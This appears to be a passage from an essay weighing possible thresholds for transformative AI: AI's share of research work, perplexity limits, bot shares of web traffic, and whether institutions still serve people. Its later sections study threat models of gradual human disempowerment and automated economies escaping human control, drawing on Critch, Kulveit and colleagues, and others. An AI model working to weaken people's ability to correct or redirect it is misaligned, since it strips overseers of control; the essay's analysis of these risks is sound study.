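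This is a share-of-work threshold for one department. Like other such thresholds, it measures who does the work, so the same index value is compatible with very different speeds. Suppose the work at level 4 takes no human time, the work at level 3 takes half as much as before, and the rest is unchanged. People would then need only about 42% of their former time and could do 2.4 times as much. If the work at level 3 took only a tenth less time, they could do about 1.5 times as much. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in letting AI grade AI's work. The index is probably most useful for following a single company over time, if the company keeps its list of tasks and its judge fixed.

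A few experiments test AI on choosing the direction of research, which people still lead. Favaro and Clark describe a test in which Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred Opus 4.5's proposals 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. For 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. AI could therefore help researchers avoid mistakes well before it could take over the choice of direction.

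In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The result is impressive evidence about research with a clear score, but how much it speeds up the development of new models depends on how much of that development can be scored clearly.

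### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

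Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the word that actually comes next had probability *p*, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among twenty words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over the two words.

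Perplexity has advantages over the pace of research as a threshold variable. Measuring it doesn't require choosing a breakpoint, estimating what would have happened without AI, or asking employees how productive they feel. An outside tester could measure every company's model on the same unpublished text, provided everyone counted words the same way. A limit on perplexity would also work even if AI research sped up for reasons nobody understood, because it applies to a model regardless of what made it better.

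Perplexity is hard to connect to ability. Language models surpassed people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were far worse than people at almost everything else, so matching human perplexity is not a useful threshold. Because text is partly unpredictable, perplexity also has a floor, near which small differences in the score could correspond to large differences in what a model can do.

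Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without making it worse at research.

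Kaplan's other objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This teaches a model to solve problems, but needn't make it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could keep training its models this way, and they could become much better at AI research while their perplexity stayed the same.

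## Machines as the main users of technology

Another possible threshold is the point when machines, not people, become the main users of technology. Unlike a limit on perplexity, this threshold depends entirely on who the user is. In *Technology’s In-Betweeness*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) drew the distinctions needed to define such a threshold.

### Three orders of technology

Floridi observes that a technology always stands between two things, as a hat stands between a person and the sunshine. In this example, the person is the user and the sunshine is the affordance, his term for what the technology acts on or responds to. A technology's order depends on what its user and affordance are.

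| Order | User | Technology | Affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Person | Axe | Wood |
| Second | Person | Screwdriver | Screw |
| Third | Factory robot | Scissors | Cloth |

First-order technology links a person to nature. Other animals have simple versions, such as sticks for foraging. Second-order technology links a person to another technology, and the two technologies often depend on each other. For example, a screw is little use without a screwdriver. Floridi thinks that the most important second-order technology is the engine, which powers other machines, and that the industrial revolution became widespread once engines were portable.

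In third-order technology, the user is also a machine. Barcodes are an everyday example, because they are made for scanners to read. People may still be "on the loop", supervising and able to step in, or they may be out of the loop and just enjoy the results.

Floridi claims that technology "starts developing exponentially" once machines are the users, but he gives no data or mechanism. One possible mechanism is that people have limited time to use things, while the number of machine users can keep growing. That would explain more use, but not necessarily faster development, which would also require machines to help with research. Exponential progress also came earlier than the claim suggests. The number of transistors on a chip was already doubling about every two years in the 1970s, long before the web and its bots existed.

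Floridi also argues that there is no fourth order, because any longer chain breaks down into groups of three. Suppose a person taps a phone, which contacts a server, which queries a database, which reads a disk. Person–phone–server is second-order, while phone–server–database and server–database–disk are third-order. The argument about chains seems right, but Floridi is wrong that the three orders cover every case. When a robot fells a tree with an axe, the user is a machine and the affordance is natural, which fits none of the orders. A threshold based only on whether the user is a machine can avoid this gap.

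### Hyperhistory

Floridi's own threshold is "hyperhistory", the stage at which third-order technology becomes necessary for development, innovation and welfare. *Hyperhistory, the Emergence of the MASs, and the Design of Infraethics* contrasts this stage with prehistory and history. Prehistoric societies have no information technology. Historical societies use it to record and transmit information, but depend more on other technologies, such as those that supply energy. Hyperhistorical societies also use it to process information, and can't "unplug" from it without shutting down. All three kinds of society exist today, and Floridi thought that most people still lived in historical ones.

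Floridi's test is whether a cyber attack could threaten a society's survival. This resembles the removal test, but with computers taken away instead of people. That happened by accident on a small scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The disruption was serious but didn't threaten any country's survival, though losing every computer for a month might. Dependence therefore comes in degrees too, and Floridi doesn't give a cutoff.

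A society can depend on machines even if people are still the main users of technology. A hospital might be unable to function without its electronic records even if doctors and nurses look up every one by hand. Machines could also be the main users of email without anyone depending on it, if most messages were spam.

### Who starts a use

We could turn the three orders into a threshold by saying that machines are the main users of a technology when other machines start most of its uses. The variable is then the share of uses that machines start, the cutoff is 50%, the domain is that technology, and the evidence could come from server logs. This threshold is more precise than most definitions of the singularity, but "start" is ambiguous.

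Whether machines count as the main users of a technology can depend on how we attribute each use. In *The second economy* (McKinsey Quarterly, 2011), the economist W. Brian Arthur describes a traveller who puts a card into an airport machine and gets a boarding pass three or four seconds later. Meanwhile, computers exchange messages about the flight, the traveller's history, security records, lounge access and the weight distribution of the aircraft. Suppose there are 100 exchanges. The traveller started only the first if we count what directly triggered each one, and machines started the other 99, but the traveller started all 100 if we trace them back to their origin.

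Under the first rule, machines are the main users of almost any computer network, while under the second they could hardly ever qualify, because some person switched on every server. A compromise is to credit a use to a person only if it responds to something they did recently, say in the last minute. A one-minute cutoff is arbitrary, but it would separate the check-in from a program that has been running unattended for years.

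Arthur calls these exchanges the "second economy". People design it but don't directly run it. Based on a rough calculation, he expected it to match the physical economy in size by around 2031. In a 2017 follow-up, he described it as an "external intelligence" that businesses can draw on from outside their own workforce.

Arthur's forecast requires measuring the second economy in money, which is difficult because it and the physical economy produce things together. If a passenger pays $300 for a flight, it is unclear how much of that to attribute to the computers that issued the boarding pass and how much to the crew who flew the plane.

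### Requests, money and decisions

Even with a rule for who started a use, whether machines are the main users depends on what we count as a use. Suppose a shop's software checks rivals' prices a million times in a week and changes the shop's price for a television three times. A shopper then looks at five web pages and buys the television for $500.

| What we count | Machines | People | Machine share |
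|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for web pages | 1,000,000 | 5 | 99.9995% |
| Money spent | $0 | $500 | 0% |
| Decisions | 3 price changes | 1 purchase | 75% |

The count of decisions is the least stable of these measures. If every price check is also a decision about whether to change the price, machines made a million decisions. Measuring by money would also be ambiguous if the shopper had told an AI agent to buy the cheapest suitable television, because a machine would have paid, but on a person's instructions.

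Request counts can also make machines look like the main users after only a small change in people's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026), a Greek news report, compares a person who visits five sites before buying something with an AI service that might visit 5,000. At those rates, bots would make half of all visits once one shopper in a thousand used such a service. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, predicts that agent traffic will be "a thousand times human traffic", possibly within five years. At the same rates, agent traffic could reach that level while people still did half of their shopping themselves.

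### The automated share of web traffic

The best-known recent measurement comes from data that Cloudflare's Matthew Prince posted in June 2026. Bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages and people made 42.6%, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). Prince had not expected bots to pass people until 2027. The data come from Cloudflare's own network, which carries more than 20% of the web, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear.

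By a different count, people still generate most of the same network's traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's figures, puts bots' share of all requests at 34.8% in June and 35.5% in the third quarter. The counts differ because a browser loading a page for a person usually also requests its images, fonts and scripts, which many bots skip. The two June figures imply that people generate about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots do.

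flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on a security blog, accuses Prince of choosing the higher number because Cloudflare sells a system for charging bots. The motive is a guess, but Prince's figure does cover only web pages. It wasn't the first crossing by that measure either. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) reports that bots unrelated to AI had already made half of page requests in 2025, more than people did.

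The 57.4% includes search engines' crawlers, monitoring tools and programs that collect text to train AI, so it doesn't measure the activity of AI agents, although SiliconANGLE (2026) initially described it that way. Prince called the data "a bit messy". Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, but they could still be a very small part of it.

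Data from DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, suggest that machines are the main users of technology. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter, but that half of these came from two Meta crawlers. Agents that operate a browser for someone made only 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of the average monthly total, though that was almost five times as many as in August.

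Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) divides the AI traffic detected in 2025 by purpose. Crawlers gathering training data made up 85%, and programs responding to a user's prompt made up 15%. If we count the second group as started by people, as the one-minute rule would, machines started most of this traffic, but largely to do the repetitive work of copying pages.

All of these companies sell tools for controlling bots, so they benefit when customers think there are many. But they can also undercount bots, because agents that imitate human browsing are hard to detect. A change in how requests are classified can also look like a change in bot traffic. TechnologyChecker found that bots' share of requests worldwide jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September. The share also rose that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, so TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what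 it counts as automated.

The bot share of traffic also varies by country. In June, bots made 76.6% of all requests in Singapore, which has many data centres, 49.4% in the United States and 11.8% in Mexico. Whether bots passed a global threshold of 50% would therefore depend partly on where companies put their servers.

### Machines that trade and machines that buy

Floridi writes that high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, accounts for three quarters of US equity trading volume. He gives no source, and the figure was probably too high even in 2013. A widely quoted estimate of 73% dates from 2009, and estimates for 2012 were closer to half. Floridi's figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of current trading.

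High-frequency trading's share of the market could be half or three quarters, depending on how we count trades. Suppose high-frequency firms account for half of all buying and half of all selling, and orders match at random. Then a quarter of trades have such a firm on both sides, half have one on a single side, and a quarter have none. High-frequency trading would make up 50% of volume if we count each side separately, but 75% of trades would involve at least one high-frequency firm. High-frequency trading is also only one kind of automated trading. A pension fund that uses an algorithm to sell its shares slowly over a day isn't trading at high frequency, though a machine places its orders.

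AI agents are already major users of some software. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that agents issue 70% of the commands that fetch data through the programming interface of Stripe, a payments company. At Alpaca, which provides an interface for trading, agents' share of monthly calls rose from under 10% at the end of 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. Both figures come from companies that want agents as customers. Programming interfaces are built for software, so agents may be replacing older programs rather than people.

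The shares are much smaller when measured in money. Osmonbekov cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that agents handle only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them, or about $200 billion. The startup Forsy estimates that agents produce $36 billion of value a year, less than a fifth of PitchBook's figure, probably because the two firms are measuring different things. PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang thinks agents can't fully take part in the economy until someone solves the problems of payment and liability.

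| What machines do | Share | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request web pages | 57.4% | June 2026 | Cloudflare |
| Make web requests of any kind | 35.5% | July–September 2026 | Cloudflare, as compiled by TechnologyChecker |
| Issue Stripe's data commands (agents only) | 70% | 2026 | Stripe |
| Do work that people could hand to agents (agents only) | About 1% | 2026 | PitchBook |

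Someone could use the first or third row to argue that machines have crossed the 50% threshold, and the second or fourth to argue that they haven't. Money seems the best of these measures for a threshold meant to mark an economic transformation, because a count of requests gives a password check the same weight as the purchase of a house.

### Mediation as a singularity

None of these counts includes cases in which a person uses a machine to make decisions about other people. *Rationality Under AI Mediation*, an essay that the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected as reliant on a language model, argues that such mediation is already a singularity. The essay's claim is that people can be forced to discard their old models of the world, as Vinge expected, even without superintelligence:

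1. Practices such as appealing a decision or holding someone responsible for it assume that people can see the same evidence and argue about reasons.
2. Machines increasingly sort the evidence first. A filter may reject a job application before any person reads it, using correlations that nobody can state as reasons.
3. The old practices then stop working even if the decisions get better on average, because there is no reason to dispute and nobody clearly responsible.

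A machine's prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a model rates someone as a credit risk, they can't borrow, so they can't build the credit history that would improve their rating. According to the essay, the problem will therefore likely remain even if AI systems do exactly what their owners intend.

The argument is strongest where a machine's decision is final and important. But the essay compares machines with an ideal that human institutions often failed to meet. A recruiter who skims 500 applications in an afternoon rarely gives reasons either, and the applicants can't see the other rejections. The essay also goes too far in dismissing explanations of AI decisions as one more layer that people can't check. An auditor can resubmit the same loan application with a different postcode and see whether the answer changes.

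Mediation could still provide a threshold variable, such as the share of important decisions that a machine settles before a person sees the case. This can differ greatly from the share of uses that machines start. If a recruiter runs a filter once and it rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, machines started none of the uses but settled 90% of the decisions. The essay doesn't propose a cutoff. According to the essay, there is no "universal timestamp", because a parolee meets such systems before a tenured professor does. If so, "singularity" is a misleading name for a change that reaches people at different times and in different parts of their lives.

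### Objections to the threshold

Floridi grants that the order of a device depends on context. A clock can stand between a person and the time, between a person and a pressure cooker, or between a computer and a task it has to run. We therefore can't sort the world's devices into orders to see which order is largest. A natural alternative is to classify each use, so that a person reading the clock counts as a human use and a computer reading it counts as a machine use.

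One problem with counting uses is that engineers can change the count without changing anything else. In a chain of *n* items that starts with a person and otherwise consists of machines, there are *n* − 2 groups of three consecutive items, and all but one have a machine as the user. The machine share is therefore (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 2). It is 67% for the five-item chain from person to disk, but rises to 90% if engineers split the same work among more servers and lengthen the chain to twelve items. Counting only uses between organisations would mostly solve this, since a company's internal design would no longer affect the count.

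A more serious objection is that machines may have become the main users long ago without any singularity. A reader of flyingpenguin's post points out that spam outnumbered genuine email about 23 years ago. Bots' share of web traffic has also crossed 50% several times. *Bot traffic up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013), from the security firm Imperva, reports that bots made 51% of visits in the firm's 2012 study and 61.5% a year later, based on 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites. Its *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015) found that people had regained the majority, with 51.5% of visits, because human traffic had grown faster than traffic from search engines and other harmless bots. In its *Bot Traffic Report 2016*, bots were ahead again with 51.8%.

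Even these dates are uncertain. Thales now owns Imperva, and a chart in Thales's 2026 report puts bots at only 39% of traffic in 2016. According to that report, bots made up 53% of traffic in 2025, which was only the second year they exceeded people. Bots therefore first overtook people in 2012 or earlier in one series and in 2024 in the other, although both series come from what is now the same company.

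One reply is that the early crossings involved the wrong kind of user. A crawler in 2012 followed fixed instructions, while an AI agent can choose which sites to visit and what to do there. If we count only machines that make such choices, their share of web use is still far below 50%, and crossing 50% might mean more. But the threshold would then depend on how much choice a machine has, which comes in degrees and is harder to measure than the number of requests.

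Arthur's work suggests another reply, that the transformation did begin decades ago but is slow. He dated the start of serious communication between computers to around 1990, compared its effects with those of the railways, and thought it might be the biggest change ever in the economy. He also said he had no interest in predicting the singularity. This reply seems better, but it means abandoning the 50% threshold. If the change took decades and was already under way when machines were a small minority of users, the year they became a majority has no special importance.

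Contrary to the final objection, who operates a technology can matter even when the machines work for people, as the airport computers do. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within an hour, while automated traders rapidly bought and sold among themselves. These machines belonged to people who wanted to make money, and many were doing what their owners had built them to do. But much of the fall took only minutes, which left people little time to understand it or step in. A threshold for this risk would compare how quickly machines can act with how quickly someone can stop them. The machines' share of all uses would be only a rough guide to that.

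## Machines as the main beneficiaries of decisions

A further threshold is the point at which most important decisions serve the goals or upkeep of machines rather than those of people. The automated traders that sold to each other in the crash of May 2010 were still used to make money for people. In Floridi's account too, people still benefit from what machines do for one another, perhaps without being aware of it. This threshold is closer to what many people fear from automation than a count of web requests is, but it is harder to measure, because a decision can serve a machine today in order to serve a person next year.

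### Deciding, carrying out and benefiting

For any decision, we can ask who made it, who carried it out and whose interests or goals it served.

| Case | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone starts a dishwasher | Person | Machine | Person |
| A driver follows a navigation app's route to a friend's house | Machine | Person | Person |
| A technician replaces a part because monitoring software says to | Machine | Person | The machine now, its owner later |
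| A robot mines ore for more mining robots and nothing else | Machine | Machine | Machines, if anything does |

These can pass to machines in different orders. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, tells the same story several ways in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one version, software replaces managers first and gives orders to human staff. In another, it replaces engineers first and managers later. Both versions end in a "production web", a network of automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing that trade with each other and need nothing from companies outside it. Competition drives the automation in both, because companies that automate less fall behind.

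In Critch's stories, the benefits of decisions are the last thing to shift from people to machines. For years the companies in the production web sell people excellent goods at very low prices, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The two look the same from outside as long as the companies still need people's cooperation.

Machines could also become the main beneficiaries of decisions early in automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before AI competes with anyone by itself. If the AI pulls those teams' work away from what people value, important work could stop serving human values even while people still hold every job.

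People can hand over decisions and still benefit from them just as much. A patient who lets a better-informed doctor choose the treatment is usually better off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI which reliably does what people want could handle many problems better than flawed humans do, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake. Counting the decisions that machines make therefore doesn't show who benefits from them.

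### Machines that absorb resources

In ordinary economics, people consume and machines are objects that people invest in. The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both in the same terms. People and machines each absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and each supply labour. People need food and machines need electricity, but he told Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that "the basic economic function is the same". If people absorb X_h and machines absorb X_m, then total output is

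Y = X_h + X_m.

This gives the beneficiary threshold a variable, X_m/Y, and one half is an obvious cutoff.

Machines that aren't very productive compete with people, because each one absorbs resources that people could have used. More productive machines add more than they absorb, so the economy can support more machines and more people. How machines and people divide the output then depends on who commands resources. Korinek lists several ways in which machines could come to command more, including higher productivity, greater patience and force. Computer viruses already take resources without paying for them.

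Funds run by AI could come to own half of the world's wealth just by reinvesting everything they earn. If they started with 1%, and their wealth grew by 8% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, this would take about 97 years, without their breaking a law or doing anything unusual in any single year. In Korinek's model, the danger to people comes from resources that nobody can make more of, such as land. If machines can pay more for land than people can, food becomes expensive. One of his proposed remedies is to reserve some property for humans.

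Korinek regards technology companies as the closest thing to such agents today and notes that they spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. Capital spending by the biggest US technology firms was far larger in 2025 but still only a little over 1% of US output, so this measure is far below one half.

But a machine can absorb resources without benefiting from them. A dairy cow eats a great deal of feed, which the farmer provides for the sake of the milk. Most server farms likewise use electricity so that people can search, watch films and send messages. Korinek's X_m can show where output goes first, but not where it ends up.

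In a more recent lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says that an economy needs neither human workers nor human demand. He says it could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", though he doesn't think people want that.

### Production without customers

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tries to describe how an economy that began by serving people could end up mainly serving machines. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customers drive their children to football practice.

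The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because doing so raises profits. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Output and profits look healthy throughout, but by the end nobody wants anything the company does.

In Alexander's simplest example of such an economy, one company makes mining robots out of steel and another uses the robots to make steel. Their survival without human customers depends on whether they produce a surplus. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. Each generation of robots is 20% larger than the last, and the twentieth generation after the first is 38 times as large as the first. If a robot mines enough for only 9 tonnes, the loop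 shrinks unless somebody outside it keeps paying. A real loop would also need power, chips and repairs, so it would have to be almost as broad as what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI.

Alexander isn't sure that such a loop could form. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve a person. The first investors also had to be people. The exceptions he can imagine are mainly accidents. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each slightly misreads what the next one wants, the mine may end up serving no one. If each company preserved 99% of the original purpose, 37% would survive a hundred steps. At 95%, less than 1% would survive. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, although customers who get the wrong goods usually complain. Alexander doesn't expect this future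 anyway, because he thinks superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before an automated economy had time to develop.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a bleaker version, a society far more advanced than ours in which nothing is conscious. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. The machines in that society don't benefit either, at least if benefiting requires the capacity for feeling or welfare.

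This makes the threshold hard to state, because if only conscious beings can benefit, machines without consciousness could absorb all the world's output and still never become the main beneficiaries. One solution is to count serving a machine's goals and upkeep as benefiting it, since neither requires consciousness. A thermostat has a goal in this thin sense. So does the automated charity Alexander imagines, which a rich donor sets up to fund mathematics and which continues whether or not anyone alive cares about the results.

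It seems simpler to set the threshold at the point where most important decisions no longer serve people, whether they serve machines or no one. Whether machines can feel would still affect how bad the result was, because contented machines would be beneficiaries, which Bostrom's world lacks. But we wouldn't have to settle that question to know whether people were still the main beneficiaries.

### A tenfold rise in output

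Suppose an economy's output rises from 100 to 1,000 while people's consumption rises from 70 to 150. The rest goes into machines and other capital. People's share of output falls from 70% to 15%, well past a cutoff of one half, yet they consume more than twice as much as before. (The starting point is realistic, since consumer spending is about 70% of output in the United States.)

A low share of household consumption in output is not enough to show that an economy mainly benefits machines. Household consumption in China has been around 40% of output or less for most of the past two decades, largely because the country invests so much, and few people would conclude that machines are the main beneficiaries of the Chinese economy.

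A better question is whether people get more out of capital than they put into it. The table compares capital income with investment. Both versions of the larger economy have the same output, investment and consumption.

| | Before | After, version A | After, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 250 |
| Earnings of machines and other capital | 40 | 950 | 750 |
| Investment in machines and other capital | 30 | 850 | 850 |
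| Net flow from capital to people | 10 | 100 | −100 |
| Human consumption | 70 | 150 | 150 |
| Human share of output | 70% | 15% | 15% |

In version A, machines cover their own upkeep and growth and still provide people with ten times as much as before. In version B, people earn 250 from their work and hand over 100 to build more machines. That could be sensible for a few years, like saving for a house. If it went on forever, people would be working to add more machines and never get anything back.

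Whether machines are the main beneficiaries also depends on what happens later. Suppose that in version A people keep consuming 150 for ten years while reinvestment raises output by 20% a year, to about 6,200. If they then start taking 70% of output again, they will consume about 4,300, and the ten years of restraint were for their benefit. If the reinvestment never stops, they will still be consuming 150, by then 2.4% of output. National accounts for the first ten years would be the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by seeing what happens afterward or by knowing something about who could change course.

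Totals also don't show how consumption is divided among people. If version A has 1,000 people, and the ten who own the machines get the 100 that capital pays out, the other 990 share 50, so each consumes 28% less than the average person did before. A threshold that treats "people" as a single beneficiary would miss this drop.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Version A looks better for people, but they now live mostly off what capital pays them instead of what they earn. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of dependence is dangerous even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has roughly these steps:

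1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. States need workers, taxes, soldiers and a good deal of voluntary compliance.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of these roles. Companies and governments that keep people in them lose ground to those that don't.
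3. Institutions then need people less, which also weakens deliberate control. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and consumers without wages have less to spend.
4. Institutions follow whatever other incentives they have, such as growth or military strength, and AI helps them to do so more effectively.
5. The losses spread. Companies that profit from AI use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and new laws let them replace more people.
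6. People eventually can't command resources or influence what happens to them.

Disempowerment might at first be only "relative", with people staying rich but losing their influence, as in the example above. In "absolute" disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy.

The fifth step includes a problem with one remedy. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone else, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them.

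The best real-world evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and so need little from their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which are fairly rich and have generous public spending. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens have money but little say. Norway also has a great deal of oil, yet it is one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. Its experience shows that a state that needs little from its citizens can go at least half a century without abandoning them. But Norway's government still needs people to run its ministries, police and army, whereas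 the argument is about states that wouldn't need people even for that work.

*Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use and argues that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to do so. If they will lose that incentive, acting early makes sense, but the tax would have mixed effects because a government that depended on the revenue would be more like a rentier state.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including AI's share of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These would be useful, but most of them measure who decides or who does the work rather than who benefits. For example, an AI that made every investment decision for a pension fund might still serve pensioners perfectly.

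The paper also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal definition, even for military systems alone. It suggests that time-series forecasting methods might eventually detect disempowerment early. Without such methods, small losses of control could go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

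### Owners, bureaucracies and earlier complaints

An obvious objection is that machines can't be the main beneficiaries as long as people own them. In the example, all of the 850 that goes into capital legally belongs to someone, and owners could in principle sell their machines and spend the money.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that ownership will matter and that AI will entrench those who already have power. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, thinks ownership won't protect even the owners. England's landed aristocrats had most of the country's wealth and power at the start of the industrial revolution, but lost their power to entrepreneurs. Nobody had to confiscate their land, because it mattered less as the economy grew around it.

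Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. If those institutions no longer needed people, they might stop enforcing people's claims against automated companies. Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) criticizes economists writing about the period after AGI for changing the numbers but assuming that the basic structure of society stays the same. Secure property rights seem to be part of that structure. Still, the possibility that owners will lose control is very different from their having lost it. Today shareholders can sell their shares, boards can dismiss managers, and companies can switch off their servers.

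A second objection is that organisations have always pursued their own growth. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in the British navy fell by about two thirds, while the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78%. C. Northcote Parkinson later used this as an example of how bureaucracies expand regardless of their workload. If the threshold requires only that an institution serve itself, we crossed it long before computers.

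But the beneficiaries in Parkinson's example were human officials. An organisation staffed by people has to keep at least its staff willing to work, and they can refuse orders or leak documents. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. An automated organisation has no such limit, which seems to be the main reason to treat AI as different from earlier bureaucracies. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the related worry that Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how well institutions serve people now. If so, people have less to lose, but they are also less able to notice and correct a further decline.

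Well before modern AI, two critics of technology argued that it had escaped human purposes. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique", the search for the most efficient method in every part of life, had become autonomous. In his view, once a method is measurably more efficient, people have little real choice but to adopt it, because everyone who doesn't will lose, and they adjust their goals to suit it. Neil Postman's *Technopoly* (1992) describes cultures that first use tools for their own purposes and later take their purposes from technology. One of his examples is the mechanical clock. Monks wanted it to keep regular hours of prayer, and merchants and employers later used it to regulate everyone's work.

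If Ellul is right about efficiency, the threshold for transformative change may lie centuries in the past. His argument is better understood as a claim about who directs technology than about who benefits from it. He was complaining that people no longer chose their ends, which can be true even if their lives improve. He could therefore accept that people have gained enormously since that threshold, and that global life expectancy has risen by more than twenty years since he wrote his book.

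It seems too strong as a claim about direction. In the late 1980s governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although these were cheap and efficient. Good substitutes soon became available, which made the phase-out easier, so the example doesn't show that people could give up a technology as profitable as AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the general point with the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Ellul would presumably answer that competition pushes them through.

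### Whether people could still reverse course

Because present benefits are hard to interpret, we might set the threshold at the point where people can no longer reverse the arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the point where people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. The paper uses a scale from 0 to 1 as shorthand for influence, but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

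This threshold and one based on consumption can lead to opposite conclusions. A country that deliberately consumed only 15% of its output for ten years, and could stop at any time, wouldn't have crossed this threshold. People who consumed 70% of output but could change nothing would have crossed it, however comfortable they were, because their comfort would depend on somebody else continuing to provide it.

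"Reverse" has to mean that people can redirect the machines, not that they can give the technology up. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count electricity as practically irreversible, but people still choose what to use it for. In version A of the example, moving 100 from investment to consumption would raise consumption by two thirds and cut investment by only an eighth. If people switched the machines off and could produce only 60 on their own, their consumption would fall by 60%. Redirecting the economy would therefore require little sacrifice, but a threat to shut it down wouldn't be very believable, so people would need some other way of getting the machines to comply.

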